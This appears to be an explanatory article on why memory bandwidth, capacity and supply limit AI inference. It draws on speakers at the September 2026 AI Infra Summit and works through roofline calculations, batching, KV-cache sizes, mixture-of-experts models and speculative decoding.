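# Memory as the main bottleneck in AI computing at the September 2026 AI Infra Summit

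## The summit and the kinds of memory discussed there

The AI Infra Summit is a yearly trade conference on the processors, memory, networks, storage and data centres used for artificial intelligence. The ninth edition ran from 15 to 17 September 2026 in Santa Clara, California. In *삼성·SK하이닉스 美 'AI 인프라 서밋' 출격…LA선 젠슨 황·나델라 뜬다*, 권 (2026) gives the organisers' figures of more than 8,000 attendees and more than 400 speakers, and lists inference among the year's main subjects. Inference means running a trained model to produce answers.

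Several speakers described memory, meaning the chips that hold a model and its working data while a processor calculates, as the main bottleneck in AI systems. The speakers were concerned with different problems, though, and had different products to sell. Some speakers' remarks are also much better documented than others'.

### Lip-Bu Tan on the shortage

Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive of Intel, gave the bluntest warning. He spoke on 15 September in a public conversation with Ed Nelson, a co-founder of the summit. Intel (2026) had announced the session as "The AI Opportunity: Silicon to Systems". *英特尔CEO陈立武：内存短缺还会继续恶化，去年年初我就提醒了* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives a long account of his remarks taken from the Korean newspaper Seoul Economic Daily. Asked which problems he hoped the next founders of AI infrastructure companies would solve, Tan put memory first, ahead of power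 and cooling. He recalled warning early in 2025, when few people grasped this, that memory might become a major bottleneck. He said that the problem had since arrived and would get worse, and that production capacity was very limited. According to Tan, many projects were running late because they could not get enough memory, and prices were five to seven times their old level. Makers of cheap and mid-priced phones and laptops were having particular trouble securing supply, he said.

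That account leaves out the words "next year". 황 (2026), in *립부 탄 인텔 CEO "내년 메모리 품귀 더 심해진다"*, reports that Tan expects the situation to worsen next year, and Fan (2026), in *Intel CEO warns of 2027 memory crunch and tighter CPU supply*, reports his warning that 2027 could be worse than 2026. The date looks sound because the two outlets agree. The price figure of "five to seven times" gives only a rough idea of the rise, because Tan named neither the kind of memory nor the starting point.

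It is safest to read Tan's remarks as being about memory in general, not only high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the expensive kind used with AI chips. HBM sits beside an AI accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as a GPU or Google's TPU. In 황's quotations, Tan speaks of "memory" throughout, and HBM appears only in the reporter's background explanation. Tan's mention of phones and laptops also supports this reading, since those devices do not use HBM.

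Tan relayed a more specific forecast, that relief will not come before 2028, at an earlier event. *Intel CEO says no memory shortage relief until 2028* (Bass, 2026), a Bloomberg report, covers his remarks on 3 February 2026 at a conference held by Cisco, the network equipment company. Tan said he had talked to two of the key companies in memory, which told him, "There's no relief until 2028." 황 also mentions 2028, but as something Tan had said earlier. The Russian site 3DNews places a similar remark in a September broadcast by Splunk, a Cisco subsidiary. Tan may well have repeated the date, but none of these reports describes him doing so on stage in Santa Clara.

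Intel has mixed interests in the memory shortage. It is the largest maker of processors for personal computers, and expensive memory makes computers harder to sell. *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 29 October Tan blamed part of a weak outlook on supply shortages and the "resulting softness in PC demand". He therefore has some reason to emphasize a shortage, and he also sees which customers are postponing orders. Intel may also have memory to sell during the shortage, if the Tom's Hardware headline *Intel CEO hints at return to the memory business* reflects his plans.

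### David Patterson and Google's case

A stronger claim than Tan's is attributed to David Patterson, a Google engineer who shared the 2017 Turing Award for his work on processor design. The claim is that memory is now the main bottleneck in AI computing, ahead of processors, and that a "memory-centric" era has begun, in which engineers choose the memory system first and fit the processor and packaging to it.

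Patterson's connection to the argument is better documented than his appearance at the summit. AI Infra Summit's *MAIN STAGE SPEAKERS*, as of June, lists Jeff Dean and Monique Picou as Google's main stage speakers and does not list Patterson in any track. Vision Systems Design's *Join the AI Infra Summit in Santa Clara this September 15-17* (2026) also names Dean as Google's keynote speaker. Patterson may still have spoken, since the June list also omits Peter DeSantis of Amazon, who did speak. Patterson's writing is therefore the safer source, and any quotation from the summit calls for caution until a recording or transcript confirms it.

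What he has written is a paper on hardware for inference, with Xiaoyu Ma of Google DeepMind. Its central sentence, which a reader quotes in an online discussion started by transpute, lists four directions for research:

- high-bandwidth flash, or HBF, for ten times the memory capacity at a speed like that of HBM;
- processing near memory, which moves some of the calculation to where the data already is;
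- stacking memory and processor on top of each other;
- faster-responding links between chips.

That list gives no reason to think AI needs more raw arithmetic, but memory isn't the only problem on it, since the last item concerns the network. A commenter in the same discussion goes further, writing that "it was always the network", and then notes that Patterson worked on a related problem in a project called IRAM. IRAM, a Berkeley project in the 1990s, aimed to put a processor and its main memory on one chip.

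Ma made a similar case a month before the summit, at a memory and storage conference also held in Santa Clara. Ma argued that models need memory that is both fast and much larger, because they now handle images, video and sound as well as text and have to keep track of longer conversations (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 HBF에 힘 실은 구글…"AI, 더 큰 메모리 필요"*).

Nikhil Cherian, who runs supply-chain infrastructure at Google Cloud, spoke at SEMICON Taiwan, a chip industry fair, in early September. TrendForce's *Google Says Memory Tops 75% of Server BOM* (2026) reports that he put high-performance memory at more than 75% of the cost of the parts in an AI server. That figure covers both HBM and advanced forms of ordinary memory, according to *Squeezing the Silicon*, the programme note for his talk. As a very large buyer, Google has no wish to talk memory prices up, but it has an interest in encouraging suppliers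 to develop new and cheaper kinds.

### The other speakers and their products

The three leading makers of memory chips, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, were all on the programme. Samsung's talk is the best documented, though at second hand. 李's *当AI进入工作流，“关键瓶颈”不止于算力，还在存储和网络创新* summarises notes that the bank Citi took on the second day. Samsung's In Dong Kim, who plans its memory products, expected demand for training to grow about threefold and demand for inference perhaps a hundredfold. He presented a series of products to meet that demand, including HBM4E, a coming generation of high-bandwidth memory that is to deliver 16 terabytes a second to each GPU. A later design, zHBM, sits on top of the accelerator instead of next to it, as today's HBM does. Samsung expects zHBM to raise performance per GPU to between four and eight times that of HBM5, but HBM5 is not out yet either, so the figure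 compares two planned products.

SK hynix sent Euicheol Lim to speak on HBF and on memory chips that do part of the calculation themselves, which reduces the need to move data to a processor. Micron was to join Microsoft and AMD on a panel about the "memory wall", an old term for processors getting faster than the memory that supplies their data. 권 listed these subjects before the event, so they show what each company wanted to discuss but not what it said. Memory makers profit when customers believe they need more memory, but their forecasts still deserve attention because they know their own output and orders better than any outsider.

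Marvell sells chips that move data around a data centre. According to 李, its speaker, Dave Lazovsky, described a different problem, in which the data a model keeps about a long text outgrows the HBM. The system then has to reload that data from slower memory or recompute it, and both take time and power. Marvell has a commercial interest in customers needing several levels of memory, because it sells the connections between them.

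Amazon Web Services (AWS) buys memory for the accelerators it designs, then rents them out. Albertson (2026), in *Full speed ahead*, reports that DeSantis of AWS told the summit that "the majority of compute is going to be serving inference". According to Citi's notes, he named memory bandwidth per unit of cost as the core advantage of Trainium, AWS's own accelerator. Bandwidth is the amount of data that a memory delivers per second. DeSantis was promoting his own company's chip, but his choice of measure is informative because he could have cited calculations per dollar instead.

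Qualcomm is a less clear case. It is preparing a design called High Bandwidth Compute, or HBC, which stacks memory directly on a compute chip. In *Forget the GPU Shortage*, sal4rkhn mentions HBC as a preview of future inference accelerators. But the remark Albertson quotes from Qualcomm's Tony Pialis is about power. Pialis called tokens per watt "the new key metric in this AI war". Power and memory are related because moving data takes energy, but the quotation doesn't show that he ranked memory first.

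Broadcom, which makes network chips, spent its session on networks. HyperAccel, a young inference-chip company with a stand at the event, had an article on the organisers' site titled *The Next AI Infrastructure Bottleneck Is Memory, Not Compute* (2026). Companies at the summit generally placed the bottleneck close to their own products, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem from the number of speakers. Statements from buyers such as Google and AWS are stronger evidence on this point than those from sellers.

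### How a language model uses memory

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Inference has two phases, prefill and decode. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt, and the accelerator can work on all of its tokens together. During decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it.

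During decode, the accelerator needs access to two sets of data. The first is the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The accelerator reads the weights it needs again at every step, however little text it is producing. The second is the KV cache, which stores intermediate results from earlier text so that the model can use them without recomputing them. The cache grows with the length of the text, and each conversation adds its own, while the weights are the same for every user.

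### From SRAM to flash

No single kind of memory is fast, large and cheap, so engineers combine several. They put a small amount of very fast memory close to the processor and larger, slower kinds further away.

SRAM, the fastest of these kinds of memory, sits on the processor chip and takes up a lot of room there for each bit it stores. Google's TPU 8i has 384 mebibytes of SRAM and 288 gigabytes of HBM, according to SEMICON Taiwan's note, so it has about 700 times as much HBM. Two chip companies, Cerebras and Groq, tried to run models from SRAM alone. Groq advertised a bandwidth of 80 terabytes a second for the 230 megabytes on its first chip. Ma and Patterson write that language models soon outgrew such chips and that both companies had to add ordinary memory outside them. Nvidia has revived the idea. It paid $20 billion for Groq's architecture, according to TechInsights' *The Inference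 Bottleneck*, and now offers, as part of a larger system, an inference chip that relies mostly on SRAM and has no HBM.

DRAM is the ordinary working memory of computers and loses its contents when the power goes off. HBM is a stack of DRAM chips placed beside the accelerator and joined to it by a very wide connection. *마이크론 "AI 성능 병목은 메모리⋯연산 속도 못 따라가는 HBM"* (황, 2026) reports from a talk by Micron that the stacks began with four layers and now reach sixteen. Heat becomes harder to remove with every layer.

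LPDDR is low-power DRAM first made for phones. It is slower than HBM but makes a large memory affordable. Intel's upcoming inference accelerator, Crescent Island, carries between 160 and 480 gigabytes of it. *인텔 "데이터센터 GPU에 LPDDR 활용 확대"…차세대 메모리 협력 모색* (권, 2026) reports that in November Anil Nanduri of Intel linked that choice to limited supplies of memory and other parts. Nanduri added that LPDDR would not replace HBM everywhere. Servers also hold DDR5, the current standard DRAM, on modules that plug in near the main processor.

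NAND flash is the storage inside solid-state drives. It keeps data without power and holds far more than DRAM in the same space at a lower price, but it is much slower, and writing wears it out. HBF would stack flash chips so that a processor can read them in parallel, filling the gap between HBM and solid-state drives.

The table gives one example of each. The HBM figures come from *Hurdles on the road to AGI*, a set of slides published at Stanford. The DDR5 and flash speeds are the limits implied by their connection standards.

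| Memory | Example | Capacity | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM | Groq's first chip | 230 MB | 80,000 GB/s |
| HBM | Google TPU v7 | 192 GB | 7,370 GB/s |
| LPDDR | Intel Crescent Island | 160–480 GB | lower than HBM |
| DDR5 DRAM | one server module | commonly 64 GB | about 51 GB/s |
| NAND flash | one solid-state drive | several thousand GB | up to about 16 GB/s |

Reading 192 gigabytes takes about 26 milliseconds from the HBM of a TPU v7, nearly four seconds at the speed of a single DDR5 module, and about twelve seconds at the speed of a solid-state drive. Servers read a dozen or so DDR5 modules at the same time, which cuts the DDR5 time to about a third of a second. That is still more than ten times as long as with HBM. This matters because a model in decode has to fetch weights for every token.

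### Too slow, too small, too scarce

Memory is too slow when the processor sits idle waiting for data. Engineers call a task memory-bound when its speed depends on how fast data arrives, so a faster processor would not help. According to the Stanford slides, the peak arithmetic speed of Google's chips rose fiftyfold between TPU v2 and TPU v7, from 46 to 2,300 trillion operations a second, while HBM bandwidth rose only about twelvefold. Micron describes the same trend across the industry. Memory-bound tasks need more bandwidth, and adding capacity at the same speed does not help.

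Lazovsky described a shortage of capacity, the amount of data a memory holds. This shortage occurs when the model and its caches do not fit in memory. HBM capacity also grew twelvefold between those two TPUs, from 16 to 192 gigabytes. Until more capacity is added, the overflow has to go into a slower kind of memory. This causes delays, and someone who measures only the delay can easily mistake a lack of capacity for a lack of speed.

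Memory is too scarce when buyers cannot get it, or cannot get it at a price they can afford. Tan was talking about this kind of shortage, which depends on factories, contracts and demand, and can hold up a project even when its design has no technical fault. More production or less demand would end the shortage. A better-designed chip would help only if it did the same work with less memory, or with a kind that is easier to buy.

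Cherian's 75% shows how easily these problems are confused. Both accounts of his talk pair the figure with the statement that AI computing, once limited by calculation, is now limited by memory. That sounds like a claim about speed or size, which a share of cost cannot establish. If memory once made up a third of the cost of a server's parts, and its price then rose sixfold (the middle of Tan's range) while everything else stayed the same, it would now account for exactly 75% of the cost. The server would have no more memory than before, and its processors would wait just as long. Google's servers surely do contain more memory than they used to, but the percentage alone does not show how much of memory's share comes from greater need and how much from higher prices.

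The remedies can also work against each other. Memory makers are shifting production towards HBM because AI companies will pay for its speed, and 황 reports that this puts pressure on the supply of ordinary DRAM. That leaves less memory for phones and laptops, whose makers Tan singled out.

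## Why memory speed limits how fast a model can answer

Whether a task is memory-bound depends on its arithmetic intensity, the number of arithmetic operations it performs for each byte it reads from memory. *QuantSpec* (2025), a paper on faster decoding, credits the measure to Williams and colleagues (2009).

### The roofline rule

An accelerator has a peak computing speed P, in operations per second, and a memory bandwidth B, in bytes per second. For a task of arithmetic intensity I, the roofline rule gives the highest speed the accelerator can reach:

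$$\text{attainable speed} = \min(P,\ I \times B)$$

On a graph, this makes a line that rises and then turns flat, like the edge of a roof. The corner lies at an intensity of P/B, which *XQuant* (2025) calls the ridge point. A task below the ridge point is memory-bound, while one above it is compute-bound, meaning that calculation speed limits it.

Nvidia's B200 accelerator can perform 2,250 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and read 8 trillion bytes a second from memory, according to *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025). Its ridge point is therefore 281 operations per byte. A task that does 10 operations per byte can run at no more than 80 trillion operations a second on this chip, which is under 4% of the peak. Doubling the chip's arithmetic speed would not make the task run any faster.

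The rule explains why prefill and decode behave so differently. To process one token, the accelerator does roughly two operations with each weight, a multiplication and an addition. During prefill of a 1,000-token prompt, it can fetch a weight once and use it for all 1,000 tokens. That makes 2,000 operations for a 16-bit weight of two bytes, or 1,000 per byte, well above the ridge point. During decode for a single user, the same two bytes serve one token, so the intensity is about 1. (A very short prompt can leave prefill memory-bound too.)

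Decode also tends to take most of the time. In *Mind the Memory Gap*, Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2025) timed four small models on an Nvidia H100, with 161-token prompts and 338-token answers. Decode took at least 95% of the total time for every model, even with as many simultaneous requests as the memory could hold.

### The speed limit for one user

Suppose a model uses 70 billion weights for every token and stores each in one byte. The accelerator then has to read 70 gigabytes from memory to produce one token. At 8 terabytes a second, this takes 8.75 milliseconds, so a single user can receive at most about 114 tokens a second.

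That token takes 140 billion arithmetic operations. A B200 handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so it could finish the operations in 0.03 milliseconds. Its arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time. Doubling the bandwidth would raise the ceiling from 114 to about 229 tokens a second, but doubling the computing speed wouldn't change it.

An operator can also raise the ceiling without faster memory. Storing each weight in half a byte doubles it but may reduce the quality of the answers. Splitting the model over eight accelerators lets each of them read an eighth of the weights, which in theory allows 914 tokens a second. But the accelerators then have to exchange results many times for every token, and network delays reduce the gain. Actual speeds fall below all these ceilings because the accelerator must also read the KV cache and rarely reaches its full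 bandwidth.

### Sharing each read among many users

The usual remedy is batching. The accelerator fetches a weight once and applies it to the next token of many users before fetching another. With N users, each weight takes part in 2N operations. If a weight occupies b bytes, the intensity is 2N/b, and the work on the weights reaches the ridge point when

$$N = \frac{P}{B} \times \frac{b}{2}$$

Nvidia lists its current Rubin accelerator at 17,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second and 19.2 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth. The ridge point is therefore 911 operations per byte, so with one-byte weights the batch has to reach about 456 users before compute becomes the limit. Nvidia's more prominent figure of 50,000 trillion operations a second would be misleading here because it applies to 4-bit numbers and assumes that the chip can skip some calculations. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches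 Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* gave an earlier bandwidth figure of 22 terabytes a second, which would lower the required batch to about 398 users.

*Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives a peak speed for Google's TPU 8i using 4-bit numbers, so the table uses half a byte per weight for that chip.

| Accelerator | Number format | Peak compute (trillion operations/s) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Ridge point (operations/byte) | Users needed |
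|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 16-bit | 2,250 | 8.0 | 281 | 281 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 16-bit | 4,000 | 19.2 | 208 | 208 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 8-bit | 17,500 | 19.2 | 911 | 456 |
| Google TPU 8i | 4-bit | 10,100 | 8.6 | 1,174 | 294 |

Batching makes inference much cheaper, but it does not make any single answer faster. On a Rubin, the 70-billion-weight model needs 3.6 milliseconds to read its weights, which limits each user to about 274 tokens a second. With 456 users, the total rises to 125,000 tokens a second, but each user still gets 274. Every additional user beyond that slows the others down. A company that sells tokens in bulk can therefore largely make up for the time spent reading weights by sharing each read among many requests, provided that enough arrive together, but this doesn't help a company that promises very fast answers.

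### Ma and Patterson's argument

Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, call inference a crisis because companies find the best models costly to serve while use of those models keeps growing. They partly blame the chips. Engineers designed GPUs and TPUs largely for training, and earlier inference versions were mostly scaled-down training systems. These designs work well for prefill, which resembles training. But they argue that a huge chip full of arithmetic units, surrounded by HBM and connected to other chips by a network built for bandwidth, is poorly suited to decode.

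Ma and Patterson report that between 2012 and 2022, the computing speed of Nvidia's GPUs on 64-bit numbers rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. The bandwidth of an HBM stack rose from 128 gigabytes a second in 2013 to 2,048 in 2026, but HBM has also become more expensive. From 2023 to 2025, the price per gigabyte of capacity and the price per gigabyte per second of bandwidth both rose to 1.35 times their earlier levels. For ordinary DDR4 memory, the price of capacity fell to 0.54 times its earlier level between 2022 and 2025, and the price of bandwidth fell to 0.45 times. Ma and Patterson attribute the rise in HBM prices to the difficulty of making and packaging taller stacks of denser chips.

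These price trends need some caution. The HBM prices come from a 2024 Citi report, so the 2025 figure is presumably a forecast. All memory prices then jumped in 2026. Ma and Patterson acknowledge the jump and expect the two trends to keep diverging in the long run, but the data cannot yet confirm this. Their point about density depends less on market prices. DRAM makers used to quadruple the capacity of a single chip every three to six years, but the latest quadrupling, from the 8-gigabit chips of 2014, will take more than ten.

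The second problem is delay. A training run can take weeks, but a person waiting for an answer expects it in seconds. Large models need several accelerators, which exchange small messages very often during decode. Because the messages are small, how quickly they arrive matters more than how much data the network can carry. Ma and Patterson therefore treat the network as a separate bottleneck.

They expect new kinds of models to worsen the memory bottleneck. Mixture-of-experts models, reasoning models that write long chains of thought before answering, models for images and video, longer contexts and the retrieval of outside documents all need more memory capacity and bandwidth. The one exception they list is diffusion, in which a model generates all its output at once and then refines it. Diffusion mainly needs more compute, which they consider relatively easy to supply.

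Only two of the four research directions, processing near memory and stacking memory on logic, raise bandwidth directly. Both shorten the path between data and processor, so more data can travel along it for the same power. High-bandwidth flash mainly adds capacity.

Ma and Patterson distinguish processing near memory from the older idea of processing in memory, which puts the arithmetic on the memory chip itself. Processing in memory offers more bandwidth per watt, 5 to 10 times the standard level compared with 2 to 5 times for processing near memory. But programmers would have to cut a model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely need to communicate. With processing near memory, the pieces can be about a thousand times larger, and the processor can use a manufacturing process suited to logic. The final direction, a faster-responding network, includes layouts with fewer steps between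 chips and switches that do some of the calculation as data passes through them.

This is a case for research, based on rough estimates rather than tests of the proposed designs. Google's own products have since provided some support for it. Three months after the paper, Google announced separate chips for training and serving models. According to Gupta and Mugazambi, the serving chip, TPU 8i, has 20% less peak compute than the training chip but 32% more HBM bandwidth and three times the SRAM. Its network also cuts the longest route between any two chips in a group of 1,024 from 16 steps to seven. Google was evidently willing to give up some peak compute for faster memory and shorter delays, at least in a chip meant for serving models.

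### How fast the gap is growing

Micron gave more recent figures in August 2026 at Hot Chips, a yearly conference on chip design. ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that AI accelerators' computing speed grows roughly threefold every two years, while HBM bandwidth grows less than twofold. Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation* (2026) gives the same rates and names the speaker as Raghu Sreeramaneni, who works on HBM design at Micron. Over ten years, these rates would raise compute 243-fold and bandwidth less than 32-fold, so the gap would widen nearly eightfold. Micron sells HBM and benefits if people believe accelerators need more of it, but Ma and Patterson's figures also imply that the gap widened, by about fivefold in a decade.

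For inference, though, both probably overstate the change. Some of the growth in computing speed comes from using shorter numbers. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* points out that a chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones also reads half as many bytes per weight, so it needs the same batch size. Ma and Patterson's comparison also uses 64-bit arithmetic, which is of little use to language models.

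A better test is how many users an accelerator must serve before compute becomes the limit. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, needed 139 with 16-bit weights. The number was 281 on the B200 and is now 456 on the Rubin with 8-bit weights, a little over three times the V100's figure after about nine years. In 16-bit arithmetic, the Rubin needs only 208, fewer than the B200, because its bandwidth grew faster than its 16-bit computing speed. The gap between compute and bandwidth has widened, but more slowly and less steadily than the headline rates suggest.

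### Each user's KV cache

Batching lets users share each read of the model's weights, but the accelerator must still read each user's KV cache separately. This is the best reason to think that large batches do not remove the limit set by memory speed.

Recasens and colleagues measured this effect by raising the batch for OPT-2.7B, a small model with 2.7 billion weights, from one request to 256. Output rose from 225 tokens a second to 7,607, only 33.8 times as much for 256 times as many requests. As the batch grew, the work on the weights involved more operations per byte, but attention, the step that reads the KV cache, stayed between 0.5 and 1. At the largest batches, the processor spent more than half of its cycles in that step waiting for data. *PAPI* (2025) finds the same split, with the weight layers becoming compute-bound above a batch of 32 and attention remaining memory-bound.

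Memory caused only part of the slowdown. In the smallest model that Recasens and colleagues tested, the GPU sat idle for up to 30% of decode time while the server's CPU prepared the next step. Running two copies of that model on the same GPU filled many of these gaps and raised output by 34%. All four models tested were fairly old and small, with at most 13 billion weights.

A Rubin takes 8 microseconds to do the 140 billion operations for one token in the earlier example, and its memory can deliver about 154 megabytes in that time. If each user's cache is larger than that, every new user in the batch adds more reading time than calculating time, so no batch is large enough to make the model compute-bound. Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, stores about 0.2 megabytes per token, going by the comparison in *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks*. A cache of that design would pass 154 megabytes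 after about 770 tokens, roughly a page or two of text. The figure of 456 users is based only on the weights, so a batch of that size would still be memory-bound with conversations of ordinary length.

Changes to the model can weaken this conclusion, and *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* makes the most serious case that they already have. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, uses multi-head latent attention. Standard attention has many parallel units, called heads, each with its own stored data. Latent attention instead keeps one compressed record per token for all the heads, and reorders the multiplications so that the accelerator can use the record without unpacking it. All 128 heads then use each byte the accelerator reads. This raises the intensity of attention from about 1 to about 100. Software that reads each record only once raises it to about 200, which is close to the 16-bit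 ridge points of the B200 and the Rubin.

The smaller cache also leaves room for more users. In a simulation of 32 B200s with conversations of 8,192 tokens, DeepSeek-R1 could serve 7,360 users at once, against 3,328 for Llama 4 Maverick and 124 for the older GPT-3. The system needed about 9,000 users to make full use of its computing power, which DeepSeek-R1 could reach with 8-bit weights but not with 16-bit weights. Memory bandwidth is therefore no longer the obvious limit for a model of this kind with thousands of simultaneous users, provided the operator has enough capacity to serve that many. For models with conventional attention, the separate caches strengthen the claim that memory is the main bottleneck. *SLIM* (2026) still describes how these limits interact at large batches and long contexts as poorly understood.

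### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its weights into groups called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion per token. For a single user, this reduces the amount of data read from memory for each token. At one byte per weight and 8 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, the maximum speed is about 216 tokens a second, compared with 12 if the model used all its weights.

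With many users, the same design makes batching less effective, because different tokens use different experts. DeepSeek-R1 uses eight of its 256 experts for each token, so each expert handles one token in 32 on average. The batch must therefore be 32 times as large before the experts become compute-bound, which on B200s means about 9,000 users instead of 281. An operator with 32 accelerators can spread the experts over them and needs only 281 users per accelerator. A small operator, or a large one with a rarely used model, will struggle to find about 9,000 users in total.

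Spreading out the experts moves much of the problem into the network, since every token has to travel to its experts and back. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* puts one such exchange at about 18 microseconds over Nvidia's fast links and 152 over a slower network, with 128 users per accelerator. Popular experts also become overloaded while others sit idle. The paper concludes that operators should focus more on the network and the balance between experts than on memory bandwidth, and that special hardware for attention is no longer necessary. In its simulations, however, processing in memory still made the experts faster when each GPU had fewer than 32 users. Mixture-of-experts models therefore weaken the case for faster memory in large, busy services but strengthen it in small ones, or wherever the operator keeps batches small to answer quickly.

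### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the draft is good, the large model produces several tokens while reading its weights only once. The method uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle, so its success is evidence that decode is memory-bound.

Speculative decoding should help less as batches grow and use up the idle capacity. *AgentSpec* (2026) reports that one such method, EAGLE-3, made a model with 8 billion weights more than 2.5 times as fast when handling one request at a time. Once the maximum batch size exceeded 32, speculation was slower than ordinary decoding. That is far below the batch sizes calculated above, but the model must now check several tokens at once for each user, some of which are wasted.

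*Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025) found that, as expected, speculation helped Llama 4 Maverick less as batches grew, but it helped an 8-billion-weight Llama more at large batches than at small ones. *Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. The large model spent most of the time checking, and the gains fell well short of the theoretical maximum.

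In a conventional model, checking extra tokens adds little time because the accelerator reads all the weights anyway (*MoE-Spec*, 2026). In a mixture-of-experts model, the extra tokens may need extra experts, whose weights must also be read. Amankulov and Mamatin (2026), in *The Limits of Speculation*, timed more than 900,000 checks of one such model on an Nvidia A100. The number of different experts involved predicted the time of a check better than any other single measure. They caution that this is a correlation, but it is what one would expect if reading the experts' weights takes most of the time. The added time can cancel the benefit of drafting tokens. With three drafted tokens, the Mixtral model ran 39% faster on code but 54% slower on mathematics, according to *Utility-Driven Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025).

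Speculative decoding works better on newer models with many small experts. *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* (Ranjan, Teru and colleagues, 2026) measured ten models and found that many gained most at or near a batch size of one. Part of the reason is that neighbouring tokens often use the same experts. When Qwen3-30B checked four tokens, it needed about 19 or 20 different experts per layer, compared with 29 if the experts had been chosen at random.

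The other explanation counts against the simplest version of the memory argument. An estimate based only on the bytes to be read predicted that this check would take almost twice as long as an ordinary step, but it took about 1.2 times as long. On an H100, the expert layers used less than half of the available memory bandwidth and the attention layers only about a quarter, because the pieces of work were too small to occupy the whole chip. Mixtral, whose experts are far larger, used 62% to 79% of the bandwidth and came much closer to the estimate. Doubling the memory bandwidth would probably make a model like Qwen3-30B much less than twice as fast when serving one user, unless programmers also found a way to use more of that bandwidth.

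## Why models need more memory than an accelerator holds

A system can have plenty of memory bandwidth but too little capacity, or the reverse. Groq's first chip could read its memory about nine times as fast as Google's TPU 8i, but held less than a thousandth as much. A server with several terabytes of DDR5 has plenty of capacity but too little bandwidth.

More capacity helps only if the accelerator can read the extra data in time. *More Performance From Every Byte* (Elmeleegy, 2026) compares HBM to a warehouse and its bandwidth to the loading docks. Once the docks are full, a larger warehouse adds cost and power use without moving more goods. Elmeleegy works for Nvidia, whose Rubin accelerator is consistent with this reasoning. According to NVIDIA (2026), Rubin has twice the bandwidth of the previous generation but the same 288 gigabytes of HBM.

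In Nvidia's main benchmark for Rubin, each user gets 160 tokens a second. If each step produces one token, the step lasts 6.25 milliseconds, and a Rubin can read only 120 of its 288 gigabytes in that time. The other 168 gigabytes can hold experts that the current tokens do not need and conversations waiting for a reply. Elmeleegy's argument is strongest for data in constant use.

### The size of the KV cache

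For a model with conventional attention, the size of one conversation's KV cache in bytes is

$$2 \times L \times H \times d \times b \times T$$

L is the number of layers, H the number of key-value heads in each layer, d the number of entries per head (the head dimension), b the bytes per number and T the number of tokens. The 2 is there because the model stores two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. The model uses the key to compute how relevant the token is to later text, and the value carries the information the token contributes.

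With 80 layers, 8 heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number, each token takes 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes. A million tokens take about 328 gigabytes, which is more than the 288 gigabytes of HBM on a TPU 8i, even before the operator loads any weights.

These are the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. It accepts only about 128,000 tokens, so its largest real cache is about 42 gigabytes. The design already saves memory by having 64 attention heads share the eight sets of keys and values. Without that sharing, the cache would be eight times as large.

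Splitting the model over eight TPU 8i chips provides 2,304 gigabytes of HBM, enough for its 70 gigabytes of weights and six caches of a million tokens each. The problem is therefore mostly cost, because each of those six users takes up more than one chip's worth of the most expensive memory. *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM* reports that in models with conventional attention, the cache often takes up most of the GPU's memory once the context reaches about 128,000 tokens.

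On-chip memory is far too small to hold caches of this size. SEMICON Taiwan's note on Google's talk describes the TPU 8i's 384 mebibytes of SRAM as a place to keep KV caches, but it would hold only about 1,200 tokens for the Llama model.

### What happens when the cache does not fit

When HBM is full, an operator can either make new users wait or remove some of the stored data. The system must then fetch the removed data from slower memory or recompute it when the conversation resumes. According to 李, Marvell's Dave Lazovsky said at the summit that the drawbacks include delay, power use and extra memory traffic.

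A conversation of 100,000 tokens with the Llama model has a cache of about 33 gigabytes. Recomputing that cache takes roughly 27,000 trillion operations, about half of them in attention, where the work grows with the square of the text's length. A Rubin running at its full 8-bit speed would need about 1.5 seconds and could not serve anyone else in that time.

Reloading the cache can be much quicker than recomputing it. Nvidia's Vera processor, which sits beside the Rubin, has up to 1.5 terabytes of LPDDR and a link to the accelerator rated at 1.8 terabytes a second. At that rate, reloading would take about 18 milliseconds. A single solid-state drive reading 16 gigabytes a second would take two seconds, which is longer than recomputing, although the accelerator could do other work in the meantime.

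These are best cases, but measurements lead to the same conclusion. Marvell describes research by its engineer Jing Ding on Llama models with 8 to 405 billion weights. Ding found that fetching the cache from the server's main memory was up to 100 times as fast as recomputing it, for contexts of up to four million tokens. However, main memory was too small for many users with long conversations.

*Productionizing TurboQuant on AMD GPUs for KV-Cache-Bound LLM Inference* (Chakrabarti, Limpus and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a system keeps running out of memory. The test ran MiniMax M2.5 on two AMD accelerators with 100 conversations, up to 32 of them active at once, each starting with about 25,000 tokens of its own history. With an 8-bit cache, only 5.3% of the earlier text the system needed was still in memory, and the system spent most of its time recomputing the rest. The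 median wait for the first token was 13.9 seconds.

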